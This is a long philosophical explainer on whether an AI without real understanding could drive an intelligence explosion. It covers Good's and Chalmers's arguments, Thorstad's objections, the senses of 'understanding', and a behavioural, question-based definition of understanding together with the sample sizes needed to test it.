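# Could an AI without real understanding produce a singularity, and can performance in a field show understanding?

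## What do "singularity" and "real understanding" mean?

An intelligence explosion, or singularity, is a hypothetical rapid rise of machine intelligence to far above the human level, in which each generation of machines designs a more capable one. Some people doubt that this could happen because they think machines do not really understand anything and so cannot take over the work of inventing their successors. Others answer that inventing successors takes only capability, meaning what a system can reliably do, judged by its outputs. Still others hold that understanding a field means having enough capability in it. The two key words in this dispute, "singularity" and "understand", each have several meanings.

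### The intelligence explosion

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Good's argument rests largely on this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than its builders and could design a machine better than itself. That machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

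Good was partly responding to people like B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be a poor investment. But he thought that if engineers could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the cost, and that Bowden had overlooked what such a machine would lead to.

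The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in a 2005 book. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) found people using it in three ways. In the loosest sense, it refers to ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, whatever drives the change. In the strictest sense, it refers to a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers gives a theoretical example in which a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and every successor can do the same. The first round takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many generations fit into four years, and intelligence, growing by a factor of 1.1 each time, passes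 every finite level. Chalmers points out that the currently accepted laws of physics rule this out, though they may allow a great deal of growth above the human level before it stops.

In the more moderate sense that Chalmers calls the core sense, a singularity is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, in which intelligent machines make more intelligent machines. Their speed need not explode too, and nothing need go to infinity. Chalmers keeps to this sense, and *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, likewise treats "singularity" as a later name for what Good described. A dispute about machine understanding also requires this sense, because in Good's mechanism the machines do the inventing. If technology changed ever faster simply because people invented things faster, it would not matter what any machine understood.

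### Three senses of "understand"

Much of the present dispute concerns language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A language model is a large neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability of each possible next token. In training, a program adjusts the network's internal numbers over vast amounts of text to improve these predictions. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, give the kind of answer that human raters prefer, and write out intermediate steps before answering (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

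Someone who says that such a system "does not really understand" may mean that it fails on a fair range of questions, that it answers them correctly but in the wrong way, or that nothing in it grasps what its answers mean. To tell these complaints apart, suppose we give 403 − 168 to a pupil, a pocket calculator and a language model, and each answers 235. Does each of them understand subtraction?

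In the **behavioural sense**, to understand is to meet a stated standard of performance on the questions and tasks of a field. If the standard is 99% correct on a thousand subtractions in figures, the pupil, the calculator and the language model may all meet it, and so all understand written subtraction. If the standard also includes explaining how the answer changes when 168 becomes 169, or why one can check the result by adding, the pupil and the model can reply but the calculator cannot. Whether a system understands in this sense therefore depends on the standard, and a system can meet a narrow standard by rote. Good noticed this in chess, where a program that beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap would have won only a "hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the first rank before play, which gives 1,440 starting positions and makes memorised openings nearly useless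 without changing the principles of the game. This was a better test of behaviour, and it did not require looking inside the program. Behaviourists recognise no other sense of understanding, because they hold that having a mental state just is behaving, or being disposed to behave, in certain ways.

Understanding in the **functional sense** requires that right answers come from internal states that play the right roles, for instance by representing how the facts of the field relate to one another. A pupil who grasps place value sees 403 as four hundreds and three ones, breaks one hundred into ten tens and one of those tens into ten ones, and so knows why the written method works. Her neighbour may have reached the same answer, 235, by memorising the steps. The calculator's circuits carry out a general procedure on digits, but nothing in it connects those digits with prices, lengths or anything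 else that people count. One would have to examine the language model to learn whether it stored many sums from its training text, relies on rough regularities, or has formed a procedure that works for any numbers, because a single correct answer is compatible with each of these.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that crude and sophisticated mechanisms exist side by side in the same model, so the useful question is which of them handles a given task. It cites "grokking", which researchers have observed in training: a model that has long seemed only to memorise its examples suddenly begins to solve new ones, and typically becomes simpler inside as it does so. In the functional sense, such a shift changes whether the model understands. Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other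 internal states, would expect understanding to depend on internal organisation in this way. Good, too, wanted more than behaviour when he moved from defining his machine to designing it. He thought that interpreting a statement's meaning as its effects on what a hearer does was useful for educating a machine but "hardly enough" for building one, because the builder cannot ignore how the machine represents meaning internally.

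In the **intrinsic sense**, to understand is to grasp meaning, perhaps consciously, in a way that neither performance nor internal organisation guarantees. Most people would say that the pupil who sees why the method works understands in this sense, and hardly anyone would say so of the calculator. People disagree about the language model. Testing it on more sums or fully mapping its network will not settle the disagreement, because this definition allows that a system could answer perfectly and have the right internal organisation without grasping any meaning. John Searle is the philosopher best known for arguing that this is possible.

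### Understanding a subject and knowing facts about it

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, distinguish it from understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises a stack of facts from a textbook and so knows a lot but seems to understand very little. A person can know that it is raining just by looking, without any idea why, but understanding a subject requires seeing how its parts relate to one another. Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, traces this idea to the Greek *episteme*, which several scholars translate as something close to "understanding", the good of grasping how the parts of the world are systematically related. Jonathan Kvanvig similarly describes understanding as a grasp of the explanatory and conceptual connections between pieces of information. Even knowing a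 cause may not be enough for understanding. In an example of Duncan Pritchard's, someone learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull makes the tides rise and fall. She now knows why they do, but one would expect her to keep asking, because she does not see how the pull produces the effect.

A person's grasp of connections shows in what they can do with them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate whether and how changing one part will affect the others. Grimm's account centres on such "what if" questions. He treats a subject as a structure of parts that depend on one another, and holds that whoever understands it can work out what would follow if some part were different. Alison Hills says that someone who understands why something is so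 can follow another person's explanation and explain the matter in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion from the reason, supply the reason when given the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. Henk de Regt also ties understanding to its use in new cases, and separates it from the *feeling* of understanding, which he considers neither necessary nor sufficient for it. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often feel they understand something when they don't, such as how the pedals drive a bicycle. Some philosophers dispute that any of this distinguishes understanding from knowledge. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa reply that ordinary knowledge already requires abilities, and Grimm argued in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006) that understanding is a kind of knowledge.

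The epistemologists were writing mostly about people, in whom the three senses usually go together, and none of their accounts matches a single sense exactly. An examiner can test the abilities on Hills's list by asking questions, so the list could serve as a demanding standard for the behavioural sense. Grimm's dependent parts and the mental maps that represent them fit the functional sense better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Christoph Kelp that separates performance from grasp even in an ideal mind. Kelp imagines a being that knows everything, including what follows from what, but is wholly passive, so it draws no inferences and makes no predictions. Kelp finds it intuitive that this being understands the world, and if it does, understanding cannot consist in doing things with what one knows. Philosophers who tie understanding to abilities can reject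 the example, since they already doubt that any amount of knowledge is enough for understanding. De Regt's point about the feeling counts against treating an experience of insight as the mark of understanding, but it leaves open whether understanding needs a conscious mind.

### The sceptic's argument

The sceptic about a singularity can now state the case in three lines:

1. An intelligence explosion needs machines that really understand.
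2. AI systems only produce outputs; they do not really understand.
3. So AI systems cannot produce an intelligence explosion.

People often support (2) by pointing to how developers train language models. They argue that a model that has learned only to predict the next token has counted, on an enormous scale, which words follow which (how often "The best pet is a" precedes "dog", how often "cat") and doesn't grasp the concepts, facts or principles behind the pattern. Beckmann and Queloz object that we can infer little from a training goal about how a network meets it. Keller and Eisenmann also think it is a mistake to infer mere memorisation from simple training, though they allow that models and people differ.

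One reply to the sceptic is to deny (1) and hold that an explosion needs only capability. Chalmers takes this view when he stipulates, for his own argument, that intelligence is only a matter of behaviour. The other reply is to deny (2). Beckmann and Queloz deny it in the functional sense of understanding, though the better mechanisms they describe exist alongside cruder ones in the same model. Someone who defines understanding by behaviour could deny (2) from test results alone, without examining the model's internals.

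Both replies can miss the point, and the argument itself can fail, if "understand" changes its meaning between the premises. For example, someone might argue that working out change takes an understanding of subtraction, that a pocket calculator has no understanding of subtraction, and that a pocket calculator therefore cannot work out change. The conclusion is false, although each premise sounds acceptable. The first premise is true if understanding subtraction means getting the differences right, and the second is true if it means grasping what the figures stand for. If the word keeps either meaning throughout, one of the premises is false.

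The sceptic therefore has to use one sense throughout the argument. The sceptic must also strengthen (2) into the claim that no AI system could understand, because (2) describes only current AI systems, while (3) rules out what they might ever do.

If "understanding" has its behavioural sense throughout, (1) is close to a truism, since a machine that designs better machines must perform well on the questions and tasks of machine design. But (2), once strengthened, is a forecast that AI systems will never perform well enough, and later systems could refute it. In the functional sense, (1) becomes a substantive claim about engineering, that nothing could design ever better machines by rote and shallow regularities alone. That is plausible but needs evidence, and researchers can look for evidence against (2) inside the models. In the intrinsic sense, (2) is safest, because no test score or account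 of the internal workings could overturn it. The sceptic then has to defend (1) by explaining why a machine that gave the same answers and built the same things as an understanding engineer would still fail to build a better machine.

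## Does the argument for an intelligence explosion need a machine that understands?

Good does not mention understanding in his argument for an intelligence explosion. He argues that a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and a sceptic may not see where to object to this step. Chalmers rewrote the argument with explicit premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

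### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
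3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

He calls (1) the equivalence premise, (2) the extension premise and (3) the amplification premise. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could succeed even if growth were much slower than enthusiasts expect. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them.

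Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly with an argument from brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Such a simulation would be an AI. He also argues from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight, but he later made this argument secondary, partly because intelligence may have evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck.

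The extension premise depends on whether people build the first AI with an "extendible" method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children, which Bowden preferred to building machines, is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not make the children more intelligent. Emulating a brain more faithfully can only match the intelligence of that brain. Machine learning looks more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

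The amplification premise is Good's mechanism. Chalmers writes δ for the amount by which the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator. If every machine can build a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, enough generations will lead to AI++. To show that every machine can do this, he needs the claim, which he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

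Readers can easily accept this thesis without noticing. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his response to 26 commentaries on the original paper, Chalmers retells a parallel that a teacher in the audience offered after a talk in Berkeley. A "superteacher" is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect such an explosion. Being 10% better at teaching need not make one's pupils 10% better at teaching, and the human brain can only learn so much. A defender of Good's argument has to show, with evidence about machine design, that designing machines is different from training teachers.

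None of the three premises is explicitly about understanding, but it could still matter in two ways. If nothing counts as intelligent unless it understands, a machine without understanding doesn't meet the definition of AI. And if a designer has to understand its work to keep improving on it, the proportionality thesis is false of machines that don't understand.

### Measuring intelligence by behaviour

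Searle and the philosopher Ned Block object to the last step of the equivalence premise. They say an emulated brain might not have a mind or be intelligent, because a system could duplicate our behaviour and still lack understanding or consciousness. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument does not depend on this. He stipulates that behaviour and behavioural dispositions are the only measure of intelligence, where "behaviour" means the physical outputs a system produces. He argues that if machines produce apparently superintelligent outputs, they will transform the world whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent.

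*Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a formal measure of machine intelligence, takes a similar position. It treats an agent's understanding as important only to the extent that it affects measurable performance, and says it is unclear how one could define "understanding" if it had no measurable effects. If understanding does improve performance in some well-defined situation, a good enough measure of performance should detect it.

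Because of the stipulation, Searle's and Block's objection does not affect the argument. If a machine designed a computer chip twice as fast as any before it, engineers could use the chip to run the next machine, even if the first machine did not understand what a chip is. The stipulation does not make Chalmers a behaviourist. He believes that a system which duplicated both our outputs and our internal computational structure would also duplicate our understanding, but he uses "intelligence" in a way that leaves this question open.

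One drawback of measuring intelligence by behavior is that the argument then predicts only machines with superintelligent outputs and doesn't establish whether they would have minds. Another is that anything with the right dispositions counts as intelligent, even Blockhead, Block's imaginary machine that takes every reply from an enormous stored list.

If "intelligence" refers only to outputs, we also lose some of our evidence for the proportionality thesis. This problem is more serious because Good's mechanism is about design. We expect a brilliant physicist to learn programming quickly because we credit her with an understanding that she can carry over to new subjects. If we don't credit a machine with such understanding, its high score on one set of tasks is weaker evidence of how it would do on another, including the design of machines. Chalmers accepts something close to this when he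 says it is far from trivial that a measure that correlates with certain capacities in humans will also correlate with them in artificial systems.

The stipulation also does not answer a sceptic who thinks that a machine without understanding would fail at unfamiliar design problems. This is a claim about the machine's behaviour, so no definition of intelligence can refute it. Behavioural dispositions include what a machine *would* do with problems that nobody has yet given it, and a record of good answers is only evidence about those dispositions.

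Others think that a singularity requires understanding. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, says that the idea rests on "Strong AI", the view that a machine could be conscious and genuinely understand just by running the right program. He argues that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight, and concludes that a human mind working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone. He calls this difference the "humanity gap".

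Bishop's argument about understanding relies on Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers perfectly in Chinese by following a program. Because his answers are perfect, the example cannot show that a machine without understanding would perform worse. Bishop's argument about insight does imply worse performance. He takes it from the physicist Roger Penrose, who uses a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no algorithm could prove. Bishop acknowledges that critics have attacked this argument at length. Chalmers adds that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanical system that relies on special quantum processes, so engineers might build an artificial system that uses them too. An explosion could also happen even if the humanity gap were permanent, because a person working with an AI could stay ahead of the AI alone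 while both became a hundred times more capable.

### An explosion without intelligence

Some critics doubt that there is any single thing called intelligence, whether measured by behaviour or not. Chalmers therefore restates the argument in terms of specific capacities. Let G be a capacity that we can compare between systems, such as programming ability. Let G′ be the highest level of G that a system can give to something it builds. Then G is *self-amplifying*, starting from us, if we can build a system with more G than we have, and if G′ rises at least in proportion to G in the systems that follow. He calls this proportionate rise "strict tracking". In symbols, whenever system *a* has more G than system *b*,

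G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

For example, suppose people score 100 on a scale of programming ability, and the best machine programmer they can build scores 110. So our G is 100 and our G′ is 110. The new machine has 1.1 times our G, so by strict tracking its G′ is at least 1.1 times ours, which is 121. If it builds a machine that scores 121, that machine has 1.1 times the G of its maker, so it can build one that scores at least 133.1. The same reasoning applies to each generation, so by induction machines can reach a score of at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ after *n* generations.

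At this rate, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations, since 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. If every machine could build one twice as good as itself, seven generations would be enough. Forty-nine generations take about half a century at one a year, or about four years at one a month. Chalmers says "soon after" because he also assumes that the machines will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

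People care about programming ability mostly because of what might come with it. Chalmers uses H for a capacity that we care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, and requires only that G loosely track H, meaning that for any level of H there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. H can therefore lag far behind G. If a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, and G grows by 10% a generation, the rise in H takes 73 generations instead of the 49 it would take if H grew in proportion to G.

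The assumptions can be even weaker. G only has to amplify itself for enough generations to get far beyond the human level, and only within one type of system. Chalmers notes that a system with far lower general intelligence than humans could start the process if it could improve itself or design better systems, though he does not think it obvious that any such system will exist.

This version doesn't require G or H to involve understanding in the intrinsic sense. If programming ability amplifies itself and other capacities grow with it, an explosion will occur unless something stops the machines from using those capacities. The argument does require that the gains from one generation to the next don't shrink too fast.

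### What happens if the gains shrink

Suppose the first generation improves on a human score of 100 by 10%, the next gains 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. The scores are then 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9, and they level off near 121 however many generations follow. Even without a ceiling, shrinking gains can rule out an explosion in practice. If the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation number), the score will eventually pass any level, but a hundredfold rise will take more than 10¹⁹ generations.

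The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected in his commentary on the original paper that a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions exclude such a series, because each machine must exceed its creator by at least δ. This shows that the argument is valid, but it doesn't show that real machines will keep improving by that much, and Chalmers grants that one can question whether they will.

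McDermott also objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers replied that he needs an extendible method only to get from AI to AI+, which requires only a little extension. After that, he expects the more intelligent systems to invent new methods. He pictures possible designs as a landscape in which height stands for intelligence. A designer who takes only small steps uphill may get stuck on a low summit, but one who notices higher ground some distance away can leap to it.

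Understanding may matter most in such "hill-leaping", because the designer has to judge that a distant design will work without having tried all the designs in between. This judgement is close to the "what if" reasoning that Grimm puts at the centre of understanding. A machine that could only vary designs it had already seen might improve them step by step but never leap to a distant one. The landscape picture gives no reason to think that the judgement also requires a conscious grasp of meaning.

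Chalmers expects the gains not to shrink. He suggests that a 10% increase in the relevant capacities would probably lead to intellectual breakthroughs, and so to a next increase of well over 10%. As evidence, he says that the difference in capacities between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, but it enabled Turing to design a computer when the average human designs nothing of importance.

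In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that this evidence is weak. It comes from a single moment in the very early history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also conflates intelligence with the ability to design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and yet unable to design a computer. Restating the example purely in terms of design ability doesn't fix it, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that his own design ability was only slightly above average.

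Thorstad also argues that good ideas generally become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind this fell eighteen-fold. The industry kept up the pace by putting vastly more labour and money into research. I think this example leaves some room for an explosion, because it shows that growth can continue while research gets harder if the effort grows too.

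 In an explosion, the extra effort would come from the machines themselves, and the open question is whether they would supply enough of it.

Thorstad attributes the growing difficulty to the problems themselves, not the researchers. A machine that fully understood chips would therefore face the same difficulty. People can doubt the singularity for this reason without claiming that machines lack understanding.

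Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his argument might largely depend on it. He added that speed and numbers could partly make up for shrinking gains. A being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be far beyond us even if its methods of thinking were no better than ours.

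### Where a lack of understanding could matter

Chalmers sorts possible obstacles to a singularity into three kinds. An obstacle is structural if no interesting capacity amplifies itself. It is a correlation obstacle if some capacity does amplify itself but the capacities we care about do not grow with it. It is a manifestation obstacle if people or machines have the capacity to build better systems but do not use it.

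He considers the most serious obstacles to be manifestation obstacles, which prevent a machine from using a capacity it has. They include disasters, shortages of energy or money, laws against building such machines, and machines that are disinclined to create successors. A lack of understanding is not a manifestation obstacle, because a machine that cannot design a better one without understanding doesn't have the capacity to begin with. Bishop suggests that a computer without understanding or consciousness could not form goals of its own, but a person can give it a goal by instructing it to build a better machine.

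A lack of understanding could, however, be a structural obstacle. If a machine can only recombine designs from its training data, the best system it can build may be no better than itself, in which case the intelligence explosion would never start. Or the explosion may start and then fade, because early improvements need only trial and error while later ones require working out why a method succeeds.

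A lack of understanding could also create a bottleneck. Thorstad gives the example of an algorithm in which nine-tenths of the component processes can run faster and the rest cannot, so the whole can become at most ten times faster. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose choosing which experiments to run takes a tenth of the time in AI research, and only people understand enough to do it. Even if machines did everything else instantly, the research would go only ten times faster, and better machines would not speed it up further.

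If a lack of understanding acted as a correlation obstacle, programming skill might grow while scientific judgement, the ability to tell which hypotheses are worth testing and what the results show, did not improve. The machines would write better and better software, and scientists would get better tools, but the machines themselves would be no better at science.

Chalmers partly answers this by arguing that G need not correlate with H itself, only with the capacity to *create* systems that have H. Programmers who are poor at chess have built programs that beat grandmasters, and a machine with poor scientific judgement might likewise build one with good judgement. But the chess programmers could tell from wins and losses whether they were succeeding. The machine would find it harder to tell whether the system it built had good judgement, especially in fields where experiments take years.

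The two kinds of obstacle can also merge. If building better AI requires both programming skill and scientific judgement, neither amplifies itself alone. Chalmers allows for this case by letting G and H be "jointly" self-amplifying, so that high levels of both lead to higher levels of each. Machines without scientific judgement would then soon stop improving at programming too.

In all of these cases, the lack of understanding is or causes a failure to do something, and people could in principle detect it from what the machines produce. This helps a sceptic who means understanding in the functional sense, since bad internal organisation can easily cause bad designs, but not one who means it in the intrinsic sense.

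### Treating intelligence as understanding

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield objected to Chalmers's argument in the same 2012 symposium as McDermott. *Introduction* (Awret 2012) reports that she denied that the brain is computational and held that consciousness is crucial for values, understanding and "wisdom". Chalmers took her main worry to be that AI would leave out understanding. He replied that his argument doesn't equate intelligence with information processing, and that it can be run as before if intelligence is equated with understanding. He argued that emulation and evolution give us reason to expect machines with human-level understanding, that extendible methods would lead to machines with greater understanding, and that those machines could create others that understand still more.

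This reply works if "understanding" is meant in the behavioural sense, because a successful emulation would by definition give answers like ours. It also works in the functional sense, because an emulation copies the internal processes that produce the answers. Greenfield doubted that anyone could copy these processes, since neurons constantly adapt to new situations. Chalmers answered that a simulation could include the chemistry that lets neurons adapt, and that the extra detail makes the task harder without changing its nature.

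If intelligence is meant in the intrinsic sense, as understanding, Searle's objection applies to the reply again. Searle denies that an emulation of a brain would understand anything merely because it ran the right program. Chalmers cannot answer by stipulating that intelligence is behaviour, because he has just agreed to treat it as understanding. He has to rely on his further view that whatever copies the brain's computational structure also copies its understanding, which Searle rejects.

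The argument from evolution avoids part of this difficulty. If evolution produced creatures that understand, and did so mechanically, then some mechanical process can produce understanding. Chalmers does not require an AI to be a computer, so people might build another kind of device that works as brains do. But this would not show that the computers we have could understand, which is what the sceptic doubts.

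The amplification premise raises a different problem for the intrinsic sense. Machines with greater understanding will create machines with greater understanding only if understanding helps them design. If it does, machines without it will design less well, and we can look for the difference in what they build. Otherwise, machines could keep getting better at design without understanding anything, and we would have no reason to expect understanding to grow as their designs improve.

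## Can understanding a field be defined by how well one answers questions about it?

To check the claim that AI systems do not really understand anything, we first need to say what would count as understanding. One proposal is to define understanding behaviourally, by how well a person or machine answers questions about a field. People often judge understanding this way. For example, a teacher sets questions to find out whether a pupil understands subtraction.

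### Turing's oral examination

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought that answering "Can machines think?" from the ordinary use of the words would mean taking an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

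Later in the paper he says that examiners already play this game without the third player, in the viva voce, or oral examination, to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagines an examiner questioning a poet whose sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the poet says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the poet says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the poet replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. It would be hard to prepare for this by rote, because each question depends on the previous answer.

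Turing was replying to Professor Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that if only the machine can know whether it thinks, then by the same reasoning only you can know whether you think. We avoid this conclusion by a "polite convention that everyone thinks", and he expected most people to accept his test rather than give up the convention.

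Turing did not define thinking as passing the test. He allowed that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and that such a machine could fail. The imitation game is also a poor test of whether someone understands a particular subject, because a machine that did arithmetic too quickly and accurately would be recognized as a machine, so it would have to make mistakes on purpose.

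### Turning the examination into a definition

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, keep Turing's reliance on answers but drop the imitation. They were impatient with a debate in which one side asserts that understanding requires a "world model", the other side asserts that it does not, and neither has defined understanding. They begin by observing that nobody simply understands. People understand arithmetic, or magnetism, or Buddhism. So their definition applies to one field at a time, and they describe a field by four things:

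- *Q*, a set of questions;
- Δ, a probability for each question, which can be higher for questions that are more common or important;
- *A*, a set of possible answers, which always includes "I don't know";
- *S*, a scoring rule that gives every answer to every question a mark from 0 to 1.

The questions and their probabilities make up the scope. The word "arithmetic" doesn't fix a scope, since we expect more from a prize-winning mathematician than from a fifteen-year-old. A scope can be infinite if a procedure generates the questions, for instance by picking two numbers between zero and a million and an operation to perform on them. The scope should also include natural rewordings of each question, so that a system can't pass by learning only one wording.

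An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". For 403 − 168, an examiner might give full marks to 235, 0.4 to 245, which results from a slip in borrowing, and 0 to 571, which is the sum of the two numbers. "I don't know" is marked according to the question. It deserves little or nothing as an answer to 1 + 1, but it is an excellent answer to whether P = NP, an unsolved problem in computer science.

Two more numbers set the standard. PG is the passing grade, for example 0.7, and RID is the highest acceptable probability of a ridiculous answer, for example 0.001. If ans(*q*) is the answer a system gives to question *q*, the system understands the field when both of these hold:

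E[*S*(*q*, ans(*q*))] ≥ PG

P[*S*(*q*, ans(*q*)) = 0] ≤ RID

Here E is the average and P the probability over questions drawn at random from the scope.

The passing grade alone would not be enough. A pupil who answered 95% of subtractions perfectly and answered "purple" to the rest would average 0.95, but most teachers would doubt that she understood subtraction. But a ceiling of zero on ridiculous answers would be too strict. People who understand a subject occasionally have odd lapses, and no finite test could distinguish a system that never gives a ridiculous answer from one that gives one once in a billion questions.

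A sceptic might accept this as a way to measure understanding but deny that it tells us what understanding is, just as a doctor can diagnose measles from the rash without thinking that the rash is the disease. Leyton-Brown and Shoham reply by appealing to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In his maxim of 1878, Peirce wrote that we should consider what practical effects we think an object has, and that our idea of those effects is "the whole of our conception of the object". On this view, two concepts with all the same practical consequences are the same concept. So if everything a system does fits the claim that it understands, we should accept the claim, and there is no deeper fact to look for inside the system.

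Peirce's maxim does not equate measles with its rash, because the measles virus has other effects, such as making other people ill. By the same reasoning, the maxim equates understanding with good answers only if understanding has no other practical effects. Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit that it has others, as when a dog shows that it understands a command by obeying, or a friend shows that she understands your sorrow by embracing you. They keep to questions because the debate about language models is mostly about answers. The maxim therefore gives more support to a definition based on everything a system can do than to one based on answers alone.

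They also consider the objection that someone might understand a question perfectly but be unable to answer it. They reply that this confuses understanding the question with understanding the field. Someone who can't solve any addition problem does not understand arithmetic, even if they understand the problems.

### How many questions it takes

Nobody can ask every question in a large scope, so an examiner has to draw a sample at random and infer the rest. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and none of the answers is ridiculous. A system that gives ridiculous answers 1% of the time would have a 37% chance of the same result (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so the examiner can't rule out a rate of 1%.

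To rule out a rate *r* with 95% confidence, the examiner needs a run of *n* clean answers that a system with that rate would produce at most 5% of the time:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

With 100 questions, this rules out only rates above about 3%. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions. As a rule of thumb, the number of questions needed is 3 divided by the rate.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham use a Chernoff bound, a more general formula that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. It gives the same results for a clean run and also covers runs with some ridiculous answers. The table shows the highest rate that the examiner cannot rule out with 95% confidence.

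| Questions asked | No ridiculous answers | Three ridiculous answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.13% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.94% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.094% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.0094% |

In their main example the ceiling is lower than 0.1%. They want a system to have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer, which requires an RID of at most about 0.05%. To confirm this with 95% confidence, an examiner would need to see about 5,800 answers with no ridiculous ones among them. The same ratio holds for a test of any length, so the examiner always needs to see a run of answers about 58 times as long as the test.

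The passing grade is much easier to check. If a system averages 0.9 over 100 questions, the examiner can be 95% confident that its true average is above 0.81, well above a passing grade of 0.7. So almost all of the testing is needed to check that ridiculous answers are rare.

A system passes the test if the evidence shows that it meets both conditions, and fails if the evidence shows that it misses either one. Otherwise there is no verdict, and the examiner has to ask more questions. For example, a system with a good average that gave one ridiculous answer in its first 100 would get no verdict. If it kept giving ridiculous answers at that rate, it would fail by the thousandth question.

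School exams are far shorter than this. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a possible reason, arguing that people misunderstand a concept in only a few, structured ways, so a few well-chosen questions will catch them. Random sampling relies on no assumption about how a system might go wrong, so it needs thousands of questions. A machine can easily answer that many, but someone has to mark the answers. Marking 10,000 answers at $10 each costs $100,000, and the examiner has to start again whenever developers retrain the model.

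### Saving questions by asking for explanations

Teachers learn more from an exam when they ask pupils to explain their answers. If a pupil answers 403 − 168 and writes out a correct general method, her teacher learns something about how she would do every other subtraction. Leyton-Brown and Shoham use explanations to reduce the number of questions needed. They define an explanation as a definite procedure, such as a computer program or an equation, that also gives the answers to many questions the examiner hasn't asked.

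In their example, half the questions in a scope are about multiplication and half are about literature. If the system supplies a correct program for multiplication, the examiner can give it full marks for that half and ask only about literature. To keep ridiculous answers below 0.1% of the whole scope, the system must keep them below 0.2% of the literature questions. Confirming this takes about 1,500 answers with none ridiculous, instead of 3,000.

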